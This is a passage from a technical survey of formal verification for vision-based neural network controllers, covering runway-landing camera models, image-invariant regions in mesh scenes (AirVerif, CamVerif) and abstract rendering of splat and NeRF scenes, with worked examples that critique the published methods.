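| BC | 2, −1 | 5, 8 | 2, 0 | 0 |
| CD | −2, 5 | 8, 1 | 4, 0 | 0 |
| DA | −1, 2 | 1, −2 | 2, 2 | 2 |

The line enters the pixel through DA and leaves through AB, so the pixel lights up.

Each sign test needs three absolute values, or six ReLUs. Two tests for each of four edges take 48 ReLUs per pixel. Santa Cruz and Shoukry count 68 in total, which leaves 20 for taking the minima and combining the edges. At 16 by 16 pixels, this makes 68 × 256 = 17,408 neurons for one runway line and 34,816 for both. The controller has two layers of 128 neurons, so the camera model has 136 times as many neurons as the controller.

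The camera network is also much larger than the networks the verifier was known to handle. Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) tested this verifier in *PEREGRiNN* on digit classifiers with 512 to 1,536 ReLUs. It fixes neurons as on or off one at a time, beginning near the input, and uses a convex solver to rule out choices that cannot lead to a violation. If the solver cannot rule out a choice, the verifier next fixes the neuron that deviates most from a real ReLU in the solver's answer. The camera network is easier to verify than its size suggests because most pixels are far from the line. Within a small cell of states, the signs in these pixels' tests never change, so their neurons behave linearly and need no search. The difficult neurons belong to the pixels that the line may or may not touch.

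### Where the network differs from a pinhole camera

For three reasons, the camera network does not produce exactly the same images as the pinhole camera, although Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that it does.

The pixel in the example should have the value 1, but its edges return 4, 0, 0 and 2. No weights can fix this completely, because a ReLU network's output varies continuously with its input, while a black-or-white pixel jumps between 0 and 1. As the line slides out of the pixel, the network's output falls gradually to zero. Multiplying the output by a large number and capping it at 1 makes the fall steeper, but still gradual. One could train the controller on the network's images, including their intermediate values, but then the aircraft's camera would have to produce the same values. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz,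 Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) instead tests whether a pixel lies inside a filled polygon and adds an explicit threshold that outputs 0 or 1.

The crossing test also misses a line that lies wholly inside one pixel. The line crosses none of the pixel's four edges, so the pixel stays dark, although the pinhole camera would light it. This can easily happen at 16 by 16 pixels. One example is a level aircraft approaching on a glide path of 3 degrees with a = 16, which corresponds to a field of view of about 53 degrees. At a distance of 1,000 m, its altitude is about 52 m, and the whole three-kilometre left-hand line lies inside one pixel, running from (7.68, 7.16) to (7.92, 7.79). The right-hand line lies inside the next pixel, so the modelled image is completely black, as it is at every distance beyond 320 m on this path. The landings that Santa Cruz and Shoukry simulate are much steeper, which makes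 the lines longer in the image, but a verifier that uses this camera network on a normal approach would analyse a blank image. An extra test for end points inside the pixel would solve the problem.

The third difference arises when the line passes exactly through two opposite corners of a pixel. Every edge then contains a corner for which O₃ or O₄ is zero. The sign test treats zero as matching either sign, so the pixel stays dark. This affects very few positions.

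### What a free fifth input costs

The camera network takes ζ₅ as an input, although the other four coordinates determine it through ζ₅ = ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃. One can calculate ζ₅ directly for a single state, but a verifier works with a whole set of inputs. The sets that Khedr and colleagues allow have flat sides, so they cannot exactly represent the curved surface that this equation describes. The easy solution is to let ζ₅ vary freely between its lowest and highest values. This over-approximation is sound, but it includes combinations of values that no camera could produce.

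In the example, if each end of the line can move by up to half a pixel in each direction, ζ₁ζ₄ lies between 15.75 and 24.75 and ζ₂ζ₃ between 74.75 and 93.75, so ζ₅ lies between −78 and −50. If ζ₅ is free in this range, O₃ for corner A runs from −30 to 26, but with the correct ζ₅ it runs only from −7 to 3. Dividing these values by the length of the line, about 7.6 pixels, gives distances from the corner. The line can pass almost four pixels from the corner on one side and more than three on the other if ζ₅ is free, while the real line is never more than about one pixel away. This difference leaves many pixels undecided in an image 16 pixels wide.

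Most of this looseness is avoidable. Write each coordinate as its central value plus a deviation, dᵢ. Then

ζ₅ = −64 + 5d₁ − 7d₂ − 12d₃ + 4d₄ + (d₁d₄ − d₂d₃)

and the bracket is never larger than 0.5 in size, because no deviation exceeds 0.5. Replacing the bracket with a number between −0.5 and 0.5 gives two linear constraints on ζ₅, which the verifier accepts. The range of O₃ shrinks to between −7.5 and 3.5, almost the true one. The 2022 paper does not explain how its queries treat ζ₅. A year later, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, calculated the product inside the model and bounded its derivatives.

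### From the network to the closed loop

The proof for the closed loop uses a finite model, as the proof for the LiDAR robot does. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the space of the new coordinates into equal cubes, and each cube becomes one state of the model. To find the possible moves out of a cube, they run the controller and the dynamics for one step from its centre. The aircraft can start anywhere in the cube, so they also need to know how far from that result it can end up.

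A growth bound provides this. It has the form

distance after one step ≤ β(distance before) + γ(difference in control action).

The functions β and γ come from the dynamics. In *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions*, Zamani, Pola and colleagues (2010) call a system with such a bound incrementally forward complete. The distance between two trajectories may grow up to the bound, so the aircraft does not have to be stable. The finite model then includes a move from the centre's cell to every cell within that distance of the centre's next position. Zamani and colleagues prove that a finite model of this kind includes an approximate match for everything the real system can do.

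The second term is hard to compute because it depends on how much the network's output varies within a cell. Calculating this exactly is NP-hard, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry say the available upper bounds are loose enough to make the method far too conservative. Instead, they assume that the control action in each cell differs from the action at its centre by at most μ, build the finite model for that μ, and check whether it satisfies the specification. To check this, they translate the model into Boolean variables and use a SAT solver to search for a forbidden sequence of moves up to a fixed length. If the solver finds none, they increase μ and try again.

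The verifier must then confirm the assumption by checking that, within each cell, the combined network's output stays within μ of its output at the centre. If every cell passes, the finite model covers the closed loop; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

The paper contains two apparent writing errors that affect soundness, both easy to correct in a program. It defines the final μ in one place as the largest value that satisfies the specification and in another as the value at which the finite model stops satisfying it. Only the first definition gives a proof. The printed algorithm also overwrites its result after every cell, so it returns "safe" whenever the last cell passes, even if an earlier one failed.

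### The landing experiment

In the experiment, the aircraft flies directly towards the runway and covers 2.5 m in each step of 0.1 seconds. The control action u is its pitch rate in radians per second, so one step changes the pitch θ by 0.1u, the distance by 2.5 cos θ metres and the altitude by 2.5 sin θ metres. The printed equations add the changes in distance and altitude, which would make the aircraft move away and climb at a positive pitch. In the plotted flight it approaches and descends, so the program presumably subtracts them. The controller learned by imitation from trajectories with different starting points.

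The grid covers values of ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃ from 0 to 16 with 16³ = 4,096 cubic cells, each one pixel wide. The specification is to avoid an unsafe region given as a distance of 800 m, an altitude of 200 m and a pitch of 1 radian. The SAT solver searched 20 steps ahead.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry tried seven values of μ between 0.1 and 1.1 and chose 1.1. The time to build and check the finite model rose steadily with μ, from 2,000 seconds at the smallest value to 7,000 at the largest. All seven together must have taken between 5 and 12 hours. The network queries took 76 seconds per cell on average. Santa Cruz and Shoukry conclude that the controller satisfies the specification.

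At that rate, checking all 4,096 cells would take 311,296 seconds, or about 3.6 days. The paper gives running times for 100 random cells and for cells 1 to 500, which together make up at most 600 cells, less than 15% of the grid. The proof must cover every cell that the aircraft can visit, because if the network exceeds the allowance in even one unchecked cell, it could cause a move that is missing from the finite model.

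Many cells can be left out, though. For an aircraft on the centre line that is still in front of the runway, with a pitch between −90 and 90 degrees, the far end of the left-hand line is always closer to column 8 than the near end. So ζ₁ < ζ₃ < 8, and at most 576 of the 4,096 cells contain a possible state. These are the right cells to check, rather than a random sample or the first 500, and checking them would take about 12 hours.

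The experiment's requirement for the controller is also loose. A pitch rate of 1.1 radians per second is 63 degrees per second. In the plotted landing, the aircraft goes from a pitch of 45 degrees to level in about 100 seconds, an average of 0.008 radians per second. A controller's command could therefore vary by over a hundred times that average within one cell, and the controller would still pass.

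The specification is also weak because it covers only 20 steps, or two seconds, in which the aircraft travels 50 m. The plotted landing starts 1,000 m away at an altitude of 1,000 m. This is about 825 m, or 33 seconds of flight, from the unsafe point, so no controller starting there could violate the specification within the horizon. Proving the landing property for this flight would take a horizon of about 1,000 steps, and the experiment does not include such a proof.

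### Pixels, metres and the growth bound

The three grid coordinates leave out ζ₄, the one that responds most to pitch. Suppose a = 16 and the aircraft is 1,000 m from the threshold at an altitude of 52 m. In the printed formulas, raising θ from 0 to 0.2 radians moves ζ₄ by 2.4 pixels and ζ₃ by about a thousandth of a pixel. A cell one pixel wide in ζ₃ therefore barely constrains pitch. For any focal length up to about 100 pixels, all pitch angles from 0 to 45 degrees fall into the same layer of the grid. The network query for a cell must cover all the images these angles produce, and the centre of the cell represents all of them in the finite model. The three coordinates also cannot distinguish positive pitch from negative, since ζ₃ depends on θ only through cos θ.

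Distance has a similar problem, because equal steps in the image correspond to very different distances along the ground. With a = 16, ζ₁ is between 7 and 8 for every aircraft more than 320 m from the threshold, so a single layer of cells covers the approach from 320 m outwards.

This matters for the growth bound because Santa Cruz and Shoukry derive it from the squared distance between two aircraft states in the original coordinates, in metres and radians, but apply it to cells measured in pixels. Two aircraft that start half a pixel apart may be hundreds of metres apart, so a bound for aircraft that start half a metre apart does not automatically hold for them. The bound may still hold for the image coordinates on this grid, but that needs a separate proof.

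Taken at face value, the published bound is also very wide. It is

β = √8 × √(r₁² + r₂² + r₃²) × e^0.1,

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the starting distances in the three coordinates. From the centre of a cube one pixel wide, the largest distance in each coordinate is 0.5, which gives β ≈ 2.7. The control term adds at least 1.2 for μ = 1.1. The aircraft can then be up to 3.9 pixels from the centre's next position in each direction, a range that touches at least 8 cells per axis and 8³ = 512 cells altogether. The paper defines its cell size of 1 as a radius, however, and with that value β doubles to 5.4. A single step could then reach at least 14 cells per axis, or 2,744 of the 4,096, except near the edges of the grid.

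With moves this long, a sequence of 20 could probably get from almost any cell to any other, including the unsafe one, so it is hard to see how the model passed the check. The program may have used a tighter bound than the one in the paper, or the unsafe point may not have been on the grid. The point's ζ₂ is 8 − a/4, which is negative if the focal length a exceeds 32 pixels. The paper gives a focal length of 400 mm but no sensor width, so the value in pixels is unknown.

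A direct calculation for this aircraft gives a much tighter bound than the published one. If two aircraft start in the same state and their commands differ by 1.1 radians per second, then after one step their positions are the same and their pitches differ by 0.11 radians. The control term in the published bound is at least eleven times that difference. Zamani and colleagues describe their construction as simple and say that tighter over-approximations of the reachable states can improve it. Later work on vision-based controllers computes such over-approximations by propagating bounds through the whole control loop.

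### Limits of the method

Santa Cruz and Shoukry name three limitations. First, after the change of coordinates, the camera model has to be piecewise linear. This works for straight lines because two end points determine everything between them. It would not work for a curved taxiway marking, or for a lens that bends straight lines. Piecewise linear functions can approximate curves, but then the proof must also account for the approximation error.

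Second, the model does not allow for noise in the image. One stray white pixel produces an image outside the set the verifier has checked, so the proof does not cover the controller's response to it. Planned extensions would add uncertainty about the camera and the environment, and disturbances such as wind. Noise would be especially awkward to add because the method depends on five numbers determining all 256 pixels. If each pixel could also vary independently, the verifier would have 256 extra inputs.

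Third, the amount of computation grows with the number of pixels. At 640 by 480 pixels, the camera network would need about 21 million neurons for each runway line. Santa Cruz and Shoukry used a version of the model at this resolution in their 2023 work on certified state estimation. Computing the possible runway images and building filters from them took about 20 minutes for each of 27 regions. That calculation bounds the images without searching through combinations of neurons, and it does not include a controller.

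## Dividing space by what the camera sees in a mesh scene

The camera network for the runway works for only one scene. Computer graphics keeps the scene and the camera separate. A designer builds the scene as a mesh, a collection of coloured triangles, and one procedure draws any mesh from any camera position. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues verify a drone's controller in such scenes in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023).

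The tool AirVerif divides space into image-invariant regions, within which the image, and therefore the network's command, stays the same. It runs the network once in each region and does not analyze the network's internals, so the network's size hardly matters. One run per region was not enough for the LiDAR robot, because its readings change continuously within each region.

### Positions that give the same image

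The drone's camera always faces along the negative z-axis. To draw a triangle, the renderer projects its three corners with the pinhole equations and finds the pixel that contains each one. It then moves each corner to the top-left corner of its pixel and colours every pixel whose centre lies inside the resulting triangle. If several triangles cover a pixel, the nearest one determines its colour. The pixels a triangle covers therefore depend only on which pixels its corners fall in.

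One vertical edge and a row of four pixels are enough to show the effect. Suppose a white wall starts at x = 0 and extends to the right beyond the camera's view, with darkness to its left. The focal length is 4 pixels, and the columns are −2, −1, 0 and 1, with the image centre between −1 and 0. From a camera at sideways position x and distance d from the wall, the edge falls in column ⌊−4x/d⌋. At a distance of 8 m this is ⌊−x/2⌋, which gives the following images:

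| Camera position (m) | Column of the edge | Image from left to right |
|---|---|---|
| −4 < x ≤ −2 | 1 | dark, dark, dark, white |
| −2 < x ≤ 0 | 0 | dark, dark, white, white |
| 0 < x ≤ 2 | −1 | dark, white, white, white |
| 2 < x ≤ 4 | −2 | white, white, white, white |

The image changes only at x = −4, −2, 0 and 2. At a distance of 4 m the strips are half as wide, so the regions seen from above are wedges that meet at the edge of the wall. Beyond x = 4 the edge leaves the view, but the image stays white. AirVerif still starts a new region there because it tracks the corners of triangles rather than the finished image. For the same reason, a corner hidden behind another object can split a region unnecessarily.

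In three dimensions, let a corner be at (x₀, y₀, z₀), the camera at (x, y, z) and the focal length a pixels. The corner stays in column n as long as

n ≤ a(x₀ − x)/(z − z₀) < n + 1.

The depth z − z₀ is positive for anything in view, so multiplying by it gives

n(z − z₀) ≤ a(x₀ − x) < (n + 1)(z − z₀).

Both inequalities are linear in the camera's position, and each describes one side of a plane through the corner. The rows give two more such inequalities, so a region is a polyhedron, which standard software can store and intersect. If a triangle extends beyond the view, the renderer cuts it off at the border, and the points where its sides cross the border must also stay in their pixels.

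Occlusion needs no constraints of its own as long as the triangles are completely in view. The renderer calculates a triangle's depth at a pixel as a weighted average of the depths of its corners. Within a region the corners stay in the same pixels, so the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are constant, and the depth is

z − (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃).

Moving the camera changes this depth by the same amount for every triangle, so the nearest triangle stays the nearest. This argument fails for triangles that the image border cuts off, because the cut slides along the triangle's side as the camera moves. The cut's depth can then change by a different amount, even if the cut stays in the same pixel. For example, if a tree stands on a road that runs out of the bottom of the image, the tree and the road have almost the same depth near the foot of the trunk, and which one is nearer could change within a region.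 The published proof that every image in a region is identical does not discuss this case. The depth of the cut is a linear function of the camera's position, so one more linear constraint per pair of triangles would extend the proof to cover it.

### Following regions through the closed loop

AirVerif divides a set of starting positions into regions. It uses a constraint solver to find any position in the set, then computes the region around it. It repeats this with a position outside all the regions found so far, and stops when none exists.

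All positions in a region then move together. In the wall example, suppose the drone starts 8 m away with x between −0.4 and 0.4. This set splits at x = 0. Each step moves the drone 2 m forwards, and the command "left" also moves it 1 m sideways. If the network commands "left" for the image with two white pixels and "straight" for the one with three, the two parts arrive 6 m from the wall at −1.4 ≤ x ≤ −1 and 0 < x ≤ 0.4. At that distance the image changes where x is a multiple of 1.5 m, so neither part needs another split.

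AirVerif also checks the space a region sweeps through during each step. The drone moves in a straight line at constant speed between images, so this space is exactly the convex hull of the region's old and new positions. If the hull touches a triangle, a collision is possible. Unlike the LiDAR method, this check detects a drone passing through a thin obstacle between two time steps.

The target is everything beyond a plane in front of the drone, and every command must bring the drone closer to it by some minimum distance. Habeeb and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the procedure always finishes and reports "safe" exactly when every trajectory is safe. It is therefore sound and complete for the modelled system, apart from the gap at the border of the image.

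The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, because every region may split after each move. A second version of the procedure therefore groups neighbouring regions that lead to the same command and moves their convex hull as one block. The hull may contain positions that the drone cannot reach. If the hull hits an obstacle, the procedure traces the colliding part backwards, step by step, to check whether any real starting position leads there. It reports a collision only if one does, so the grouping does not change the result.

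### Searching for collisions first

A third procedure looks for as many collisions as possible, for example to collect cases for retraining the network. It follows the most dangerous regions first. To rank them, it gives every point in space a potential, 1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + …, where d₁, d₂, … are the distances to nearby obstacles. The gradient of this potential points towards the obstacles. A region's priority is cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the direction the network commands. With a single obstacle straight ahead, a region where the network commands "straight" scores 1, and one where it commands a 30-degree turn scores 0.87.

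Habeeb and colleagues compared this search with random simulation that used the same ranking but followed single points instead of regions. Each method had 30 minutes in each of nine scenes. In seven scenes, the simulation found no collisions, while the region search found between 1 and 12. If only a small part of the starting set leads to a collision, random points are likely to miss it, but a region search eventually covers the whole set. In the other two scenes, collisions were common and simulation did better. It found its first collision within a second. In total, it found 23 collisions in one scene and 15 in the other, compared with 8 and 3 for the region search.

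### The road-following drone

The tests use a controller from a real quadcopter that had flown along several roads. Its network has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. It takes 49 by 49 pixel colour images and outputs a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. The synthetic scenes show a road with tree-like obstacles and contain 16 to 286 triangles. The drone usually starts somewhere in a 1 cm wide cube and has to travel 9.5 m.

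In 18 tests with a 30-minute limit, the basic procedure proved 2 cases safe, found a collision in 7 and left 9 undecided. In the undecided cases, it had followed only 9 to 86 paths to the target. The version with grouped regions had no time limit and decided all 18 cases, finding 11 safe and 7 unsafe. Most of its proofs took between 3 and 40 minutes. In the largest scene, the solver could not list all the images from the 1 cm cube, so the proof covers only a quarter of that cube. The basic procedure often found collisions faster, sometimes within 10 seconds, because it follows one region as far as possible before computing the next.

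### Why the number of regions explodes

The camera's dimensions give a rough estimate of the number of regions. Its focal length is about 68 pixels horizontally and 92 vertically, so for a corner 10 m away, each region is about 15 cm wide and 11 cm high. The chance that a boundary between two columns passes through a given 1 cm cube is about 7%, and for rows it is about 9%. With 100 such corners, boundaries cut the cube about 7 times in one direction and 9 times in the other, which makes roughly 8 × 10 = 80 regions. With 1,000 corners, there are about 6,400. Doubling the resolution in both directions doubles the cuts in each, which makes nearly four times as many regions. These estimates are for a single time step.

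Each region also becomes harder to compute in a large scene, because every visible corner adds constraints and the solver has to exclude every region already found. In a scene of buildings with 5,187 triangle edges, AirVerif needed more than nine hours to find 22 regions of the starting cube.

### Interval images

*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) presents CamVerif, a tool that computes one interval image for a whole box of positions instead of trying to list every image. The interval image gives a lower and an upper bound for the red, green and blue values of each pixel.

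CamVerif divides the box into image-invariant regions for each triangle as if it were the only one in the scene. This is quick because only the triangle's three corners can move to a different pixel. CamVerif then records two intervals for each pixel. The colour interval contains the triangle's colour if the triangle covers the pixel from some position in the box, and the background colour if it misses the pixel from some position. The depth interval runs from the triangle's smallest depth at the pixel to its largest. The largest depth counts as infinite if the triangle misses the pixel from some position in the box.

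CamVerif then merges the triangles at each pixel. Let u be the smallest of the triangles' largest depths. If u is finite, some triangle covers the pixel from every position in the box at a depth of at most u. This triangle hides every triangle that is always farther away than u, so CamVerif discards the hidden ones and combines the colour intervals of the rest.

In the paper's example, a red triangle stands in front of a green one against a white background. At one pixel the red triangle's depth is always between 10 and 10.5, while the green one's ranges from 20 to infinity. The green triangle is never visible there, so the pixel is certainly red. At another pixel the red triangle is sometimes missing, so its depth ranges from 10 to infinity and the pixel may be red, green or white. Each of the pixel's three colour values can then be 0 or 255. The resulting intervals contain all 16.7 million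 colours, including black and blue, although only three are possible.

The merging step also loses information wherever two triangles meet. Suppose a white wall consists of two triangles, and their shared edge moves across a pixel as the camera moves within the box. The pixel is always white because one triangle or the other always covers it. But each triangle misses the pixel from some camera positions, so its largest depth is infinite and it doesn't count as hiding what is behind the wall. The pixel's interval therefore includes everything along that line of sight, as well as the background. Dividing the wall into smaller triangles barely changes the real images but adds more shared edges, so a detailed mesh can produce looser bounds than a simple one of the same shape.

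*Abstract Rendering* measures this loss in tests as the gap between a pixel's lower and upper colour, which is 0 if the colour is known and about 1.73 if it could be anything. For small camera movements, the average gap was 0.03 to 0.05 in interval images of a scene with pine trees and about 0.1 in those of a street scene. The largest gap in each image was between 1.25 and 1.62. Most pixels are thus known almost exactly, but a few could be almost any colour. Each image took 2 to 26 minutes to compute.

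### From interval images to a verdict

CamVerif passes the interval image to α,β-CROWN, a network verifier that combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. For each of the three commands, the verifier checks whether any image within the bounds could lead to that command. CamVerif then moves the box once for each command that remains possible, which produces a tree of boxes. Unlike AirVerif, CamVerif needs a network small enough to verify. The verifier must also cover combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces.

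If a box hits an obstacle, the collision may be spurious, caused only by loose bounds. CamVerif traces the colliding part back to the last place where several commands were possible and computes a new interval image for that smaller volume. If the result is still inconclusive, it cuts the volume into smaller cubes and repeats the check. After a fixed number of rounds, it divides the remaining volume into image-invariant regions. In principle, the method therefore always reaches the correct verdict, but in the hardest cases it takes as long as the old method.

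The published formulas take a triangle's colour from only one of its corners, so they are sound only if each triangle has a single colour, but the scene format allows a different colour at each corner.

### Larger scenes

Habeeb and colleagues ran both tools on the drone and on a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line on the floor. They trained the robot's network on computer-generated images of the warehouse. The table shows eight of the cases that CamVerif proved safe. Each box has three possible commands, and the last column shows how many of these the interval images ruled out.

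| Scene | Edges | Distance | AirVerif | CamVerif | Boxes | Commands ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1 | 36 | 10.5 m | 3 min | 3.4 min | 12 | 24 of 36 |
| Road 2 | 39 | 10.5 m | 2 min | 3.2 h | 84 | 124 of 252 |
| Road 6 | 336 | 10.5 m | 17 min | 12 min | 12 | 24 of 36 |
| Road 7 | 636 | 10.5 m | 28 min | 4.8 h | 145 | 121 of 435 |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | no result | 48 min | 12 | 23 of 36 |
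| Pine trees | 11,091 | 6.5 m | no result | 64 min | 9 | 18 of 27 |
| Largest warehouse | 50,376 | 10.5 m | no result | 36 h | 218 | 81 of 654 |
| London street | 68,400 | 10.5 m | no result | 3.4 days | 403 | 0 of 1,209 |

AirVerif did not finish in any scene with more than 700 edges. It also failed in a simple road scene when the starting cube had sides of 3 cm, while CamVerif found a collision there in about an hour. But AirVerif is often the better tool in small scenes. Of the 15 cases that both tools finished, AirVerif was more than 20% faster in seven or eight (the two papers give different times for one scene), and CamVerif was that much faster in three. CamVerif can spend extra time ruling out spurious collisions. On the second road, it had to cut the boxes into 240 pieces to rule out three of them, while AirVerif completed the whole proof in two minutes.

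As the last two columns show, the interval images for the first road left exactly one command for each box, so the 1 cm cube never split and the proof follows it along a single path of 12 steps. Each step must therefore cover almost a metre. The real drone takes an image about every 33 milliseconds and would have to fly at more than 25 metres per second to cover that distance between images, so the model presumably uses much longer time steps. At 1 metre per second and 30 images per second, a drone would need over 300 steps to cover the same path, and the cube could split at each one.

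For the London street, however, the interval images did not rule out any command in 3.4 days of computing. The drone is safe there because no sequence of the three commands leads to a collision. Taken at face value, the table shows that the same proof would hold for any controller that chooses between these commands, even one that ignores its camera. The result shows that CamVerif can process a mesh of this size, but it is no evidence that interval images of such a mesh are tight enough to verify a controller that depends on its camera. The pine tree scene is better evidence for that, since only one command remained possible for each of its nine boxes.

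Five further tests increased the distance to 25.5 m, in scenes with 7,779 to 50,376 edges. After 20 hours, CamVerif had neither proved safety nor found a real collision in any of them. Habeeb and colleagues write that CamVerif would prove all the environments safe if it had enough time, but this assumes that these five cases are safe, which the unfinished runs did not establish.

The starting sets are also tiny, at 1 cm cubes. A window 1 m wide, 1 m high and 1 cm deep contains 10,000 of them. Checking one cube took 204 seconds on the simplest road, so checking them all one after another would take about 24 days. The cubes can be checked independently, so many computers could share the work, and larger boxes might be enough in open areas.

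### What the mesh and the camera leave out

Both methods assume that the mesh is exact, that nothing in the scene moves and that colours never change. Habeeb and colleagues suggest building meshes of real test tracks with existing methods for reconstructing cities, but they do not include the reconstruction error in the proof. To support using synthetic scenes, they cite track tests by Fremont and colleagues, in which 93.3% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. This is good support for using simulation to find bugs, but it is less reassuring for a proof, since about one in 15 of the runs that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track.

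The renderer is another simplification. A real pixel averages the light over its whole area, so its brightness changes gradually as an edge moves across it. With 256 brightness levels, the 2 m strips in the wall example would shrink to about 8 mm. Sensor noise would also make any two photographs unlikely to be identical. Image-invariant regions of a useful size therefore depend on the renderer's rule of moving corners to pixel corners. Interval images could in principle allow for gradual changes and noise by widening the bounds, but the published version uses the same renderer.

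The controller must also stay fixed, because retraining it changes the commands. Habeeb (2025), in the thesis *Reasoning about Safety of Camera-Based Neural Network Controlled Systems*, studies how to carry a proof over to a new version of a network by bounding how much the two versions' outputs can differ for the same input. The test case for this part is a rocket landing system.

The most restrictive assumption for a vehicle is that the camera never rotates. When the modelled drone "turns left", it moves 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead while its camera keeps facing forwards. If the drone turned to face its new direction, an object at the centre of the image would move sideways by 68 × tan 30°, or about 39 pixels. The edge is only 24.5 pixels from the centre, so the object would disappear from view.

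Habeeb and colleagues propose an extension for the case where each command turns the vehicle by a fixed angle, regardless of its position. Every region would then have one known heading, and its boundaries would still be planes. This works only if the initial heading is known exactly. If the heading can vary within a region, its sine and cosine enter the constraints and the boundaries become curved, so polyhedra cannot describe the regions exactly.

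## Bounding every image of a reconstructed scene

Abstract rendering computes an abstract image of a scene reconstructed from photographs, and it allows the camera's orientation to vary along with its position. The mesh methods, by contrast, need a scene made of triangles and a camera that never turns. Five researchers at the University of Illinois developed abstract rendering in two 2025 papers that share the main title *Abstract Rendering*. In March, Li, Ji and colleagues presented AbstractSplat, which works on Gaussian splat scenes. In December, at the NeurIPS conference, Ji, Li and colleagues presented AbstractRender, which also works on neural radiance fields (NeRFs).

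Both tools start from the program that renders such a scene and replace each of its operations with bounds.

### Rendering a splat scene

A Gaussian splat scene consists of many soft, semi-transparent blobs. Each blob has a centre μ, a covariance matrix Σ that sets its widths and tilt, an opacity o between 0 and 1, and a colour c. A training program adjusts these numbers until the rendered images match a set of photographs. The renderer computes each pixel's colour in four steps.

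**World to camera.** The centre becomes μ_c = R(μ − T), as for any point. The covariance matrix rotates with the camera to become Σ_c = R Σ Rᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The pseudocode for AbstractRender omits the final Rᵀ, presumably by mistake, since RΣ is generally not a covariance matrix and the pseudocode for AbstractSplat includes it.

**Camera to image.** The centre (X, Y, Z) follows the pinhole equations and lands at a position μ_p in the image. A real perspective view would distort the blob slightly, because its near side looks larger than its far side. The renderer ignores this and treats the projection as linear around the centre. It uses the matrix of derivatives

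J = [ a/Z, 0, −aX/Z² ; 0, b/Z, −bY/Z² ]

where a and b are the focal lengths in pixels, and the blob's covariance in the image is Σ_p = J Σ_c Jᵀ. *SplatCtrl* (2026), a robot control method that uses splat scenes, gives the same formula.

**Opacity at the pixel.** A blob fades with distance from its centre. At a pixel u, its opacity is

α = o · exp( −½ (u − μ_p)ᵀ Σ_p⁻¹ (u − μ_p) ).

A round blob with a width (standard deviation) of σ pixels has an opacity of o · exp(−r²/2σ²) at a distance of r pixels from its centre, where o is its opacity at the centre. If o = 0.8 and σ = 4, the opacity 4 pixels from the centre is about 0.49.

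**Blending.** The renderer sorts the blobs by the depth of their centres. Each one contributes its colour times its opacity, dimmed by all the blobs in front of it:

colour = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ × (product of 1 − αⱼ over all blobs j in front of i).

If a white blob with opacity 0.8 is in front of a white blob with opacity 0.5, the pixel has brightness 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The remaining weight of 0.1 goes to the black background.

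### Rendering along a ray

A NeRF has no separate objects. One network returns the opacity per metre at any 3D point, and another returns the colour of the point seen from a given direction. To render a pixel, the program follows the ray from the camera through that pixel up to a maximum distance L. It divides the ray into N equal segments and queries both networks at the middle of each segment. A point with density ρ gets the opacity

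α = 1 − exp(−ρL/N).

With L = 10 m and N = 100, a density of 5 per metre gives an opacity of about 0.39 for a 10 cm segment. The program then blends the N points as it blends blobs, except that their order along the ray is already known.

### Passing two lines through the renderer

Li and colleagues prove that any continuous function on a closed, bounded set can be enclosed between two piecewise linear functions as tightly as desired. CROWN can bound addition, multiplication, division by a positive depth and the exponential, which are continuous. According to the University of Illinois' *code and data from our lab* page, the software is built on auto_LiRPA, a library for this kind of bound propagation.

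A single blob shows how the bounds pass from one operation to the next. Suppose a round, fully opaque blob 4 pixels wide is 10 m away, the focal length is 500 pixels, and the blob's centre appears 8 pixels to the right of the pixel of interest. If the camera moves s metres to the right, with s between 0 and 0.1, the distance between the centre and the pixel shrinks to r = 8 − 50s pixels, and the blob's opacity at that pixel is exp(−r²/32).

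The distance is already linear in s. Its square lies between a tangent and a chord,

11r − 30.25 ≤ r² ≤ 11r − 24,

and substituting r gives 57.75 − 550s ≤ r² ≤ 64 − 550s. Enclosing the exponential in the same way and rounding outwards gives

0.01 + 6s ≤ α ≤ 0.22 + 7s.

Over the whole movement, these lines allow opacities from 0.01 to 0.92, while the true range is 0.14 to 0.75. Interval bounds would be exact for this single blob, but the lines are tighter once several blobs contribute to the pixel. Suppose a second blob moves away from the pixel as the first one approaches, so that its opacity lies between 0.61 − 6s and 0.92 − 7s. The sum of the two opacities then lies between 0.62 and 1.14, because the terms in s cancel. Intervals give 0.27 to 1.51, and the true range is 0.78 to 0.89. CamVerif's intervals were too wide for the same reason on the white wall made of two triangles.

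Three parts of the two renderers need more than this standard treatment: the inverse Σ_p⁻¹, the sorting by depth, and the long products in the blending formula.

### Inverting the covariance matrix

The adjugate method, the textbook way to invert a small matrix, rearranges the matrix's entries and divides by the determinant. If the determinant's bounds come close to zero, the bounds on the quotient become very wide. Bounding the numerator and determinant separately also ignores that they contain the same entries.

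AbstractSplat uses a Taylor series instead. It picks a reference matrix X₀ in the middle of the range and writes any other matrix X in terms of its deviation, Δ = −(X − X₀)X₀⁻¹. Then

X⁻¹ = X₀⁻¹ (I + Δ + Δ² + … + Δᵏ) + remainder,

where I is the identity matrix. No entry of the remainder is larger in size than

‖X₀⁻¹‖ · ‖Δ‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − ‖Δ‖).

The norm ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the formula requires ‖Δ‖ < 1. (The proof in the March paper drops the minus sign in Δ, and the NeurIPS paper restores it.)

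The same method works for ordinary numbers. To find 1/2.4 from the reference 2, we set Δ = −0.4/2 = −0.2. With k = 2, the series gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 + 0.04) = 0.42, and the remainder is at most 0.5 × 0.008/0.8 = 0.005. The true value, about 0.417, lies between the resulting bounds of 0.415 and 0.425.

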